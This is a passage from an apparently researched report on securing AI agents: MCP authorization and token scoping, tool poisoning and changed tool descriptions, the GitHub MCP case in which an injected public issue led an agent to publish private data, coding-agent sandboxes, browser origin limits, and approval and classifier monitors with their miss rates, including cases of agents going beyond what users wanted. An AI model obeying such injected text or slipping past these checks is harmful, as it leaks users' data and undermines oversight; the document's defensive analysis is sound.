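Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own longer version, which has several related requests per task. With label checks on, fixed attacks of the kind used in the FIDES tests never succeeded on AgentDojo and succeeded in 0.2% of cases on the longer version. The checks also made SPA complete far fewer tasks. On AgentDojo its completion rate was 53.0% without them and 29.0% with them, and on the longer version the rates were 62.5% and 35.3%. When an earlier result was available to a later request, SPA retrieved it from memory 89.9% of the time with the checks on and 95.4%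 with them off. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the lost tasks to plans that pass outside data to a tool requiring trusted input, such as a plan to pay a genuine invoice using the amount and account number printed on it.

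## Tool servers under the Model Context Protocol: whose authority a call carries

CaMeL and FIDES need someone to write a policy for every tool, which is easiest when one developer controls all the tools. But many agents use tools that other organizations write and run, and they increasingly reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling external tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and the major model providers have since adopted it, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of published servers. The project that maintains MCP reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The current revision of the standard is dated July 28, 2026.

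When a tool belongs to someone else, a call may pass through software with several owners before it takes effect. The damage an attacker can do depends on whose permissions the call carries at each step.

### Host, client, server and service

The host is the application the user works in. It contains the orchestrator and, for each server, creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. The server offers tools and turns each tool call into a request to a service, such as GitHub or an expense system. The server may run on the user's computer or elsewhere on the internet, and its author may have no connection with the host or the service.

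| Link | What crosses it | What the receiving side should check |
|---|---|---|
| User to host | Requests and approvals | Who has logged in |
| Server to host | Tool descriptions and results | Treat both as untrusted data |
| Client to server | Arguments and an access token | Whether the token is meant for this server and covers this tool |
| Server to service | A request and a second token | Whether this user may take this action on this item |

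The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for permissions and consent. The full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to inspect another. But the orchestrator usually puts text from all the servers in one context window, so a result from one server can influence the arguments the model sends to another.

The client requests a list of tools from each server, and the orchestrator adds their names, descriptions and parameter formats to the model's context window. The server's author therefore writes part of the model's input. In an attack known as tool poisoning, an instruction hidden in a tool's description can affect the model even if the model never calls that tool.

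Servers can also attach annotations describing a tool's behavior. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host should not skip an approval just because an unknown server has labeled its own tool harmless.

### One call made for an employee

Suppose an employee asks her assistant to submit the expense report for her trip to Lisbon. The company uses a remote MCP server that connects to its expense service. After the orchestrator has given the model the list of tools, the call proceeds as follows:

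1. The model requests the tool "submit report" with the argument 731, the report's number.
2. The orchestrator checks that the task allows this tool and shows the employee the report for confirmation.
3. The client sends the request to the server with an access token in a separate header.
4. The server checks that the token is valid, was issued for this server and permits submitting reports.
5. The server sends the request to the expense service with a second token, which identifies the employee to that service.
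6. The service checks whether she may submit report 731.

The model supplies only the tool's name and the number. The access token never enters the context window, so no text there can make the model change it or copy it into a reply. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send the token in the header of every request and forbids putting it in the web address.

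The service rejects the call if an injection in a scanned receipt changes the report number to that of a colleague's report. But if the injection substitutes the number of another of the employee's own unfinished reports, every identity check succeeds, and only the confirmation in step 2 can catch the change.

The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to remember something between calls gives the model a handle, such as the ID of a shopping cart, to include in the next call. The handle passes through the context window, where an attacker might read or replace it. The Model Context Protocol guidance calls a handle "a name, not a capability," so the server should confirm that the handle belongs to the user identified by the token before using it. A server without logins cannot do this, so its handles should expire and be hard to guess.

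These rules cover servers reached over HTTP. A server on the user's computer often communicates through standard input and output. Under the specification, it should take credentials, which may be long-lived keys, from its environment, meaning settings on that computer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute about identity for AI agents, warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

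### A shared account, the user's full token or a narrow one

The second token in the example could instead be the key to a single account that the server uses for everyone. Every request would then reach the service under the same identity, so the service could not check whose reports the employee may submit. The server would have to make that check, duplicating rules that the service already has. One missing check would expose every employee's reports, and the service's logs would not show who made a request.

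Passing the employee's full authority to the agent restores the service's access checks. But an attacker can then use prompt injection to reach everything she can access, including parts of the service unrelated to the task. NIST also objects that the logs attribute the agent's actions to her. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it.

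A narrow token permits only some of the user's actions. If *P*(*u*) is the set of actions user *u* may take and *S*(*t*) is the set that token *t* covers, the agent can take only the actions in both sets:

*A* = *P*(*u*) ∩ *S*(*t*)

With a full token, *S*(*t*) contains everything in *P*(*u*), so the agent can do whatever the user can. With a shared account, the agent can do whatever the account can, regardless of who makes the request.

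| Credential | What an injection can reach | Whom the logs name | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | All the account's data, unless the server checks each user | The account | The server has to duplicate the service's permission rules |
| User's full token | Everything the user can access in the service | The user | Little setup, but a large potential loss |
| Short-lived token for one service and task | What the task needs | The user and agent, if the token identifies both | More setup, more consent pages and more blocked requests |

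A shared account is still reasonable for information that every employee may read, such as the list of company holidays.

Limiting a token's scope and shortening its lifetime protect against different attacks. An injection acts while the agent is working, when even a five-minute token may be valid, so a short lifetime does little to stop it. Lifetime matters when someone steals the credential, because a key that lasts 90 days gives a thief up to 2,160 times as long to use it as a token that lasts an hour. NIST recommends binding a token to a cryptographic key that the client holds, so that a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

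Narrow tokens are harder to arrange than the table may suggest. Most permissions in ordinary tokens cover a broad category, such as "write files," rather than a single task. NIST mentions a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more specific permissions, but the service has to support it.

MCP lets a client start with few permissions and ask for more when a server refuses a call. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends this because people often decline long lists of permissions, and revoking one powerful token interrupts everything that uses it. But each new request should include the permissions the client asked for earlier, so that the user does not lose them. By the end of a long session, the agent may therefore hold a much broader token than its current step requires. A cautious host could discard the token and start again with each new task, though users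 would then see more consent pages.

A client can also start by requesting too many permissions. If the server does not specify which permissions a request needs, the client asks for all the ones the server advertises. According to the guidance, that list should be short, and publishing every possible permission is a common mistake. If a server's author makes that mistake, even a client that follows the rules can ask for more than it needs.

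### Tokens that work for only one server

An access token has an audience, the server for which the login system issued it. Suppose the employee also connects a travel server run by a criminal. The criminal could make that server direct her client to the login system that the expense server uses, then try to use the resulting token on the expense server. To prevent this, the client names the intended server when it requests a token, and each server rejects any token issued for a different one. The expense server would therefore reject a token issued for the travel server.

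Since June 2025, MCP has required clients to name the intended server, which stops malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this protection works only if the login system supports audiences, and some may not. Clients must name the server even without that support, so that the protection works once the login system adds it.

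A related rule forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to the service behind it. The specification requires a separate token for that service. Passthrough would be the easiest way to build the expense server because it avoids a second token, but the same token would have to work at both the server and the expense service. The server's operator, or anyone who broke into the server, could then use the token directly at the expense service, bypassing any limits the server puts on requests. The service's logs could also show the wrong source for requests.

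If the server keeps the second token for each employee, it becomes a valuable target, much like the LiteLLM gateway that stored model suppliers' keys. The company has to trust the server's operator or run the server itself.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification also makes authorization optional. A server that accepts calls from anyone can still comply, so a buyer cannot tell from an MCP label whether the server checks who is calling.

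### Consent for each client

A proxy server gives many clients access to one outside service. Some proxies identify themselves to that service with a single fixed ID, whichever client made the request. This can make the proxy a confused deputy, even without prompt injection.

Suppose an employee approves the proxy's access to her cloud storage. The storage company's login page saves a cookie recording that she approved the proxy's ID. Later, an attacker registers a client with the proxy and gets her to open a link that starts a login for that client. Because the request carries the proxy's ID and the cookie records her approval, the storage company skips the consent page. The proxy then sends the attacker a code, which he can exchange for a token that lets him use her storage through the proxy.

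The employee had agreed to one client's access, and the proxy applied her consent to another. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check it before contacting the outside service. For a new client, the proxy must display its own consent page showing the client's name, the permissions and the address that will receive the result. That address must exactly match the one the client registered.

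This adds a page for each new client, but an unfamiliar name or address should give the employee a reason to stop.

The July revision also discourages the registration method that this attack exploits. Clients should instead identify themselves with a document at a web address they control. The older method still works, so proxies that support it still need the consent check. Even with the new method, malicious software on the user's computer could impersonate a trusted client, because the document proves who controls a domain but not which program on the computer is receiving the login result.

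### The GitHub case

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed how GitHub's official MCP server could expose private code. Their account, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), describes a user with one public repository, several private ones and an assistant connected to the GitHub account. The server could reach every repository because it used the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.

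Anyone on GitHub can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers put a prompt injection in such an issue. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the injection, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The leaked information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

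The GitHub server worked as designed and its tools were genuine. The user's permissions covered each call, since she may read her private repositories and write to the public one. The table shows what would have changed if the agent's token had covered only the public repository.

| Boundary | What happened | With a token for the public repository only |
|---|---|---|
| Public issue to context window | The agent read a stranger's text | No change |
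| Tool call to private repositories | GitHub accepted the user's broad authority | GitHub refuses the request |
| Action in the public repository | The agent published private data | The agent can still open a pull request, but it has no private files to put in it |

GitHub already offered tokens restricted to one repository, as a commenter pointed out in the forum discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*. The token for this request could also have been read-only, which would have prevented the agent from opening a pull request.

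The narrow token does not remove private text left from earlier in the conversation, so the host should start each repository's work in a fresh context. The host should also choose the token from the user's request before the agent reads any issues, as in plan-then-execute. Some legitimate tasks need two repositories, such as copying a fix from a private project to a public one. For those, the user would have to approve a broader token or move the change herself.

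Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but considers ordinary token permissions too rigid. It proposes software that monitors tool calls and allows only one repository per session. This is more convenient because the user can keep one broad token and work on a different repository in the next session. But GitHub would still accept that token for every repository it covers, so any call that bypassed the monitor could reach the private ones. The example rule compares the repository named in each call, so a developer would need to separately handle any tool that searches all repositories. Invariant Labs sells the monitoring software, which gives it a reason to prefer this approach.

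By default, Claude Desktop asked users to approve each tool call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking could have prevented the leak, but the researchers suspected that many users choose to allow every call. Their demonstration used one model from 2025 and gives no success rate, so it does not show how often the attack would work against current models.

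A repository token also doesn't limit access through the other servers in a session. If the assistant can read the user's email through a second server, an attacker could use the malicious issue to request that email instead. In a post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) concludes that "the risk profile is a property of the session, not of any single server." Only the host has the full list of connected servers, so it has to apply a test like the Rule of Two to the whole set. It should use its own record of which tools read private data, read strangers' text or send data out, because a malicious server could misdescribe its tools.

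### Changed descriptions and malicious servers

A company may approve a server after reading its tool descriptions, but the server can change them later. MCP allows this because services add and remove features. A server may notify clients that its tool list has changed, but an attacker who controls the server has no reason to send that notice. Developers call a harmful change made after approval a "rug pull."

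*Same Name, Different Server* examined servers in an MCP registry, a public directory. Half of those with more than one version had changed their advertised description, software packages or web addresses between versions. Two in five had done so without changing their identifiers, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Many of these changes were probably ordinary updates or changes of hosting company, and the paper does not claim that the owners were malicious. But someone who relied on the name could not have told an ordinary change from a malicious one.

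The registry keeps no version history of tool definitions at all, so a company has to save its own copy when it approves a server. For each tool, the client can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes:

fingerprint = *H*(name, description, parameter format, annotations)

The client recomputes the fingerprint whenever it fetches the list. If the fingerprint differs from the approved one, the orchestrator keeps the new definition out of the context window until someone reviews it. The reviewer should read the complete definition, including parameter descriptions, because any of that text could contain an instruction. A server may legitimately show different tools to users with different permissions, so one approved list may not cover every user.

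This will interrupt work after harmless updates. Pinning a description also does not pin the code behind it, so the operator of a remote server can start copying every request to a second address without changing the description. For a local server, the company can pin the package version, as with LiteLLM, and review the code. For a remote one, it can record the host's address but still has to trust the operator.

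Token audience gives some protection when a server moves. The old token is valid only for the old address, so the client should request a new token before it sends calls to the new host. That request may bring up a consent page, which gives the user a chance to notice the move. Token audience does not help with servers that require no login.

Two servers may both offer a tool called "search," and the Model Context Protocol specification does not guarantee that server names are unique either. The host should prefix each tool's name with its own label for the server, so that a new server cannot receive calls meant for an approved one.

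Companies can enforce a list of approved tools at a gateway. Since July, each HTTP request has had to include the tool's name in a header, which lets the gateway block a tool without reading the rest of the message. The header has to match the name in the message, or an attacker could put an approved tool in the header and call a different one. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog defines an error for mismatches.

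A malicious server can also attack the client before any tool call. During login, it supplies web addresses for the client to visit, which might point to private systems inside the company's network. The security guidance advises clients to refuse private network addresses and check every redirect. A local server is more dangerous because it runs as a program on the user's machine with the client's privileges. Before installing one, the client must show the user the exact command it will run. Few users can judge whether that command is safe, so limiting what the program can access protects them better.

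### Surveys of deployed servers

Researchers have measured MCP servers in several ways, and their samples overlap to an unknown extent.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected projects from six online markets. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested servers running on the internet. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) scanned for servers four times in July 2026 and tested some of them for vulnerabilities.

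| Study | Sample | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* | 8,401 valid projects | More than half were abandoned or of low value |
| Zhou and Zhang | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% exposed tools without authentication |
| Zhou and Zhang | 119 servers that used OAuth, the login standard behind MCP's tokens | Every server had at least one flaw, with 325 in total |
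| Padilla | 640 confirmed servers, 414 of them tested | 91.8% of those tested lacked OAuth, and the tests found 68 vulnerabilities |

The 40.55% and 91.8% figures measure different things, since a server without OAuth may still require an API key. Padilla's tests may also have over-represented open servers, because outsiders can examine them more easily. Leaving a server open can be reasonable when it has little to protect, as with a public weather tool. But Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run system commands without any access control, which is much harder to justify.

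Zhou and Zhang's second result suggests that adding a login is not enough to secure a server. The 119 servers they tested averaged 2.7 flaws each, and 96.6% had problems with the client registration method that the July revision has since discouraged. But they could test only a small share of the servers they found, so these figures may not hold for the rest.

About 41.6% of the servers that Padilla confirmed disappeared within the three days between scans. Padilla attributes this to rapid deployment without security review, though many of the servers may have been experiments or had temporary addresses. Either way, it is risky to let employees connect to whatever they find in a public directory. A company could instead keep its own list of reviewed servers and name a person responsible for each.

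### The US project on agent identity

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In February 2026 it proposed a project on how companies should identify agents and control their access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper, lists MCP and OAuth among the standards the project might use. The project would cover how access systems distinguish agents from people, how users delegate authority to agents, and how logs link an action to both the agent and the user. It would also track where an agent's data came from, as FIDES does with labels.

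The first phase would cover agents inside companies, including those for office work, security and software development, but not RAG systems or agents from untrusted outside sources. Many of the paper's questions have no settled answer. One is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Another is how to decide whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources, a problem that separate tokens for each service do not solve.

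The comment period ended on April 2. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk, reports more than 600 formal responses. By then the center had published a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still listed the project as seeking comments and a draft project description as a future step.

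The planned guide, which is to include a working example built in the center's laboratories, will therefore probably not be published soon. Companies can replace shared keys before then, because NIST says that standards already exist for short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a fixed audience.

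## Coding and browser agents: limits on files, networks, websites and approvals

A narrowly scoped access token limits what an agent can do at one service. But a coding agent also runs commands on a developer's computer, and a browser agent can act on any website where its user is logged in. A developer can write a policy for a fixed set of tools, but not for every possible command or click. The final boundary therefore has to restrict the actions themselves by limiting which files a command can change, which outside computers it can contact and which websites the agent can use.

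Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. If *p* is the probability of a failure and *L* is the loss it causes, then:

expected loss = *p* × *L*

Better training and filters reduce *p*, but *L* has grown. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. Zuplo's *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (2026), a software vendor's commentary on the same post, reports that prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive attempts. A failure rate of a few percent is serious when an agent has that much access.

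### Why a coding agent needs limits on both files and networks

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop and send the fix to GitHub. The agent has to read the code, install a software package, edit files and run tests. If the package's documentation contains an injection, the agent may run a harmful command with all the developer's permissions. Her computer holds the SSH keys she uses to log in to the shop's servers.

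A sandbox can limit both the files and the networks that the agent's commands reach. Limiting only one of them leaves a serious gap:

| | Open network | Restricted network |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted files** | An attacker can steal secrets and alter the machine | An attacker can alter the machine, and may use that to get around the network limit |
| **Restricted files** | An attacker can steal anything the agent can read | An attacker can damage the project and misuse approved hosts |

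The risk in the top right cell is less obvious. A harmful command may have no network access, but it can change a program or settings file that is later used outside the sandbox, where network access is open.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code with limits on file and network access. By default, Claude Code asks the developer before it changes files or runs most commands. With the sandbox on, commands can write to the project folder but not to the rest of the computer, and they can contact only approved hosts. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also cover any script or program a command starts.

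Inside the limits, the agent can run commands without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but does not explain how it measured the change. The reduction would probably be smaller for projects that need more outside services.

### A network proxy with a list of approved hosts

The network limit depends on a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 describes what happens to a command's request on Linux:

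1. The command has no network connection of its own, so it sends the request to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
2. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the developer's lists of approved and denied hosts.
3. If the host is on neither list, the request waits for a decision, usually from the developer. A stricter setting refuses it automatically.
4. For an approved host, the proxy looks up the numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the developer's own machine.
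5. Otherwise the proxy connects.

The list of approved hosts starts empty. The developer in the example would have to approve GitHub and the site that supplies the package.

An attacker may also be able to use an approved host. The developer needs GitHub to deliver the fix, but anyone can open a GitHub account and receive data there. According to Zuplo, data left by a permitted route in the two most instructive failures in Anthropic's post. In one, a team playing the attacker tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and credentials leaked in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so an injection filter or an origin label would probably not have flagged it. A network limit that excluded the destination would still have stopped the leak.

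The proxy also relies on the hostname that the command supplies and does not normally decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might exploit this to reach an unapproved host. A company can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. This gives stronger protection but takes more work to run.

Most database clients do not use the proxy, so they cannot connect from inside the sandbox even to an approved host. Docker, which runs software in containers, does not work in the sandbox at all. The developer can exclude a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with her full access. Excluding a script in the project folder is especially risky because the agent can edit the script before running it.

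### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent cannot leak a key it never receives. Anthropic's Claude Code on the web runs each session in a sandbox on a remote server and keeps the developer's GitHub token outside it. The sandbox contains a limited credential that works only with a special proxy. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks this credential and confirms that the code is going to the permitted branch, a separate line of work within the project. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request.

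This prevents theft of the token but not every misuse of it. An agent compromised by prompt injection can still send bad code to the permitted branch, and the proxy will attach the token. The token's scope therefore matters as much here as it does for tool servers.

By October 2026, Anthropic had added a similar option for developers' own computers. A command receives a placeholder instead of the credential, and the proxy substitutes the real value in outgoing requests. Developers can list the hosts that may receive each credential. If they list none, the proxy inserts the real value for every approved host, so a broad list of approved hosts weakens this protection as well. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to make the substitution, and the decryption feature is still experimental.

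### Disposable environments

An operator can delete a sandbox after each task and start the next task from a clean copy. This removes any program the agent altered and any instruction an attacker left in a file. It does not recover stolen data or undo changes already made outside the sandbox.

The most important thing that leaves a coding agent's sandbox is the code. Anthropic points out that an agent can alter the project in any kind of sandbox if it can write to the project folder. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could hide a flaw in the bug fix, which would take effect when the shop installed the new version. Someone therefore has to review the change before it is used. The sandbox doesn't change the endpoint boundary either, because the model's supplier still receives the files the agent reads.

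Sandboxes for testing agents also need their own verified boundaries. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that OpenAI agents under test reached Hugging Face's real systems in July 2026. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team tests its browser agent on thousands of simulated websites. The agent can enter a real web address, but the sandbox captures the request and sends it to a local copy of the site, so no request reaches the public internet. Each test starts from the same clean state.

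### Default settings in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic claimed that its sandbox left even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated," but the 2026 documentation says that the sandbox is not "a complete isolation boundary." The default settings partly explain the difference.

| Setting | Default in October 2026 | Stricter choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | An administrator requires it for everyone |
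| Coverage | Shell commands (text commands to the operating system) and the programs they start | Run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine |
| Reading files | Almost the whole computer, including credential files | Block reading outside the project |
| Sandbox cannot start | Commands run without it | Claude Code refuses to start |
| Command fails in the sandbox | The model may ask to run it outside | Disable this option |

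The default for reading files seems to me the most dangerous one for someone who has just turned on the sandbox. A command can still read their SSH keys, so only the network limit stops it from sending them elsewhere, and that limit may allow connections to a host as open as GitHub.

Claude Code's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox, as do local MCP servers. The built-in tools follow separate permission rules, so the list of hosts approved for commands does not limit what the web tool can fetch. Running the whole program in a container closes this gap but takes longer to set up.

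The sandbox stops commands from changing Claude Code's settings files, even inside the project folder, so an injected command cannot widen its own permissions that way. A developer who turns off file isolation removes this protection.

### Browser agents and the same-origin policy

Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which prevents code on one origin (roughly, a site's address) from reading data on another. A recipe page, for example, cannot read the email its visitor has open in another tab. But a browser agent may be able to read both, because moving information between sites is part of its job.

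Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read another site's data. The same-origin policy still restricted the page's code, but the attacker could use the agent to read the data instead.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google's browser tries to restore the boundary. Suppose a user asks the agent to collect the ingredients from a recipe site and put them in her cart at an online grocery. For each task, Chrome's design keeps two sets of origins. The agent may only read the sites in *R*, and it may read, click and type on the sites in *W*. Data can then move only in this direction:

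*R* ∪ *W* → *W*

If the user is logged in to 50 sites, an unrestricted agent could carry data from any of them to any other, which makes 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible routes. If *R* contains only the recipe site and *W* only the grocery site, one route remains, from the recipe site to the grocery site. Her bank is in neither set, so an injection in the recipe cannot make the agent open her bank account.

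A web address can carry private data out when the browser loads it, as in EchoLeak, so Chrome lets the model open only addresses that are already public. Chrome also prevents the model from reading embedded content, such as advertisements, that comes from unrelated origins.

The first version tracked only the read-writable set, so the recipe site would presumably be in *W*, and the agent could type the user's grocery details into a form there. Parker writes that Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them.

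Origin limits cannot separate a stranger's text from private data on the same site. A webmail site shows an outsider's message and the user's own mail under one origin, and an agent that answers the user's mail needs permission to write there. An attack through the outsider's message would therefore never cross an origin boundary.

### A critic that does not see the page

Chrome's planning model reads web pages, so a prompt injection can influence the actions it proposes. Before each action, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's request. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model can try another or, after repeated failures, hand the task back to the user. Parker says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design.

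In the grocery example, the critic should reject a proposal to open the user's email. It would have more trouble catching a false product review that leads the agent to buy an expensive olive oil, because adding olive oil to the cart fits the request. The critic has too little context to detect that the recommendation came from an attacker.

An attacker may also be able to influence the critic indirectly. If the description includes words the planning model wrote, such as the text of a message, a planner compromised by prompt injection could make them sound harmless. Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic directly. Google Cloud goes further, promising in an August 2026 summary that the critic will veto a hijacked action instantly, but no model can guarantee that.

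Chrome's other controls are a mixture of fixed rules and model judgments:

| Control | How Chrome decides |
|---|---|
| Which sites are relevant to the task | Model judgment, without page content |
| Withholding content from other sites | Fixed rule, once the list exists |
| Which addresses the model may open | Fixed rule |
| Whether an action serves the request | Model judgment by the critic |
| Whether a page contains an injection | Model judgment by a classifier |
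| Confirmation before banking or medical sites | Fixed list of sensitive sites |
| Confirmation before a purchase or message | Largely model judgment |

As the first two rows show, the browser can reliably enforce a list of sites, but a model decides which sites belong on it. If that model wrongly accepts an attacker's site as relevant, the browser will enforce a list that includes it. Using a separate model for this decision is still better than leaving it to the planning model, because the separate model has not read the attacker's page.

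The protection in the last row is the weakest, because Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions. Saved passwords are better protected, because the agent must get the user's confirmation before Chrome signs in with one, and the model cannot read the password. Google measures how often attacks succeed against these defenses, but Parker gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell how much each defense contributes.

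### Google's later design for Gemini

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an agent that both browses the web and writes code. In its example, the user asks why her electric bill was so high. Gemini opens the utility's website, downloads old statements and writes a script to analyze them.

By default, the browser and the script run in a small, hardware-isolated virtual machine in Google's cloud, separate from the user's own browser and its logged-in sites. When Gemini reaches the utility's login page, it hands her the remote browser to sign in. The login can remain saved there until she clears it, so the environment is not fully disposable.

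Before a command runs, fixed rules allow routine operations, and a model checks ambiguous ones against the request and the earlier steps. A separate model checks actions on outside websites. It is supposed to trigger a confirmation prompt before a high-impact action, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site. This is sensible because someone who chose "Always allow" while comparing electricity rates may not have meant to authorize a new contract. But a model classifies which actions are high-impact, and Google publishes no error rates for that model.

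### Writing the approval screen

Human approval helps only if the approval screen describes the real action, so Lee and Voicu want the orchestrator, not the model, to write the description. For a coding agent, the orchestrator can show the exact command, the folder where it will run and the hosts it can contact. If the command starts a script, the screen should also show the script's contents, since its name may not indicate what it does.

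Claude Code's sandbox makes part of this information reliable. In its automatic mode, the model lists the hosts that a command needs, and if a rule requires the developer's approval, the screen shows those hosts beside the command. The list is useful even if the model omits a host, because the proxy would then refuse the connection to it.

A browser agent's actions are harder to describe. The orchestrator can identify the button the agent is about to click and the site it is on, but the site controls what the click does. A button labeled "Continue" might place an order. The browser can show the site's true address, but the site supplies the product and price on the page, and these may be false. In Parker's example, the agent stops at the payment page and asks the user to complete the purchase, so she at least sees the page herself. A confirmation from her card issuer would be more reliable,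 because it can show the amount and recipient from the payment request.

### Approval fatigue

An accurate approval screen does not protect users who have stopped reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. The controlled study mentioned earlier is stronger evidence, because only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

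The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A sandbox that removes most prompts might keep a developer's refusal rate closer to 17%, but that is still poor. The testers were working in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own projects.

Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let the agent run essentially any code without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A company that relies on these prompts should therefore check whether its developers still see them.

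Users paid more attention to larger decisions. When Claude presented a plan for a task, they rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections were surely about quality rather than safety, but the rate suggests that people do read requests when they are rare and concern something they care about.

### A classifier in place of the user

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the developer doesn't have to. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, explains that the classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. It therefore never sees a malicious web page, like Chrome's critic,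 and the agent cannot argue it into approving a command.

In the study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding human review of the same prompts would have helped very little. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product, but even a large error would leave the classifier well ahead of the testers.

The result depends on the commands being obviously dangerous. In a March test by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode as a whole missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The agent carried out many risky actions by editing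 project files, which auto mode allows without a classifier check.

The 81% is therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, but unclear requests also cause errors in the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a developer who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change may not want the change's history erased. The classifier will make this mistake more often in tests that rely more on unclear requests.

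Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in an isolated environment.

### Reversible actions and spending limits

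Approval tries to prevent a bad action, while a spending limit or an undo option reduces the harm if the action happens anyway. The difference is easy to see with money. Suppose an attacker gets a shopping agent to propose a $2,000 purchase. If the user refuses such requests as often as the testers did, the expected loss is:

(1 − 0.136) × $2,000 = $1,728

A card with a $100 limit caps the loss at $100, even if the user approves everything. The limit has to apply to the total for the week or month, because otherwise an attacker could make the agent buy something for $99 twenty times. It should also be set with the card issuer, so that the agent cannot raise it. The drawback is that the user has to step in for any large purchase she wants. Kanchwala's opinion piece *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* advises readers to use a low-limit card and to delegate only chores they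 can reverse.

In Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because the developer can review and reverse them with version control, which records each saved state of the code. This protects only work that the developer has saved in version control, and only if the agent can't erase the record. A copy of the record on a server where the agent has no permission to delete anything would survive if the agent erased the original.

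Online actions can often have a reversible stage too. The agent can fill a shopping cart and leave the purchase to the user, or write an email and hold it for ten minutes before sending. The user can cancel during the delay, but if nobody checks, the agent will still send the email.

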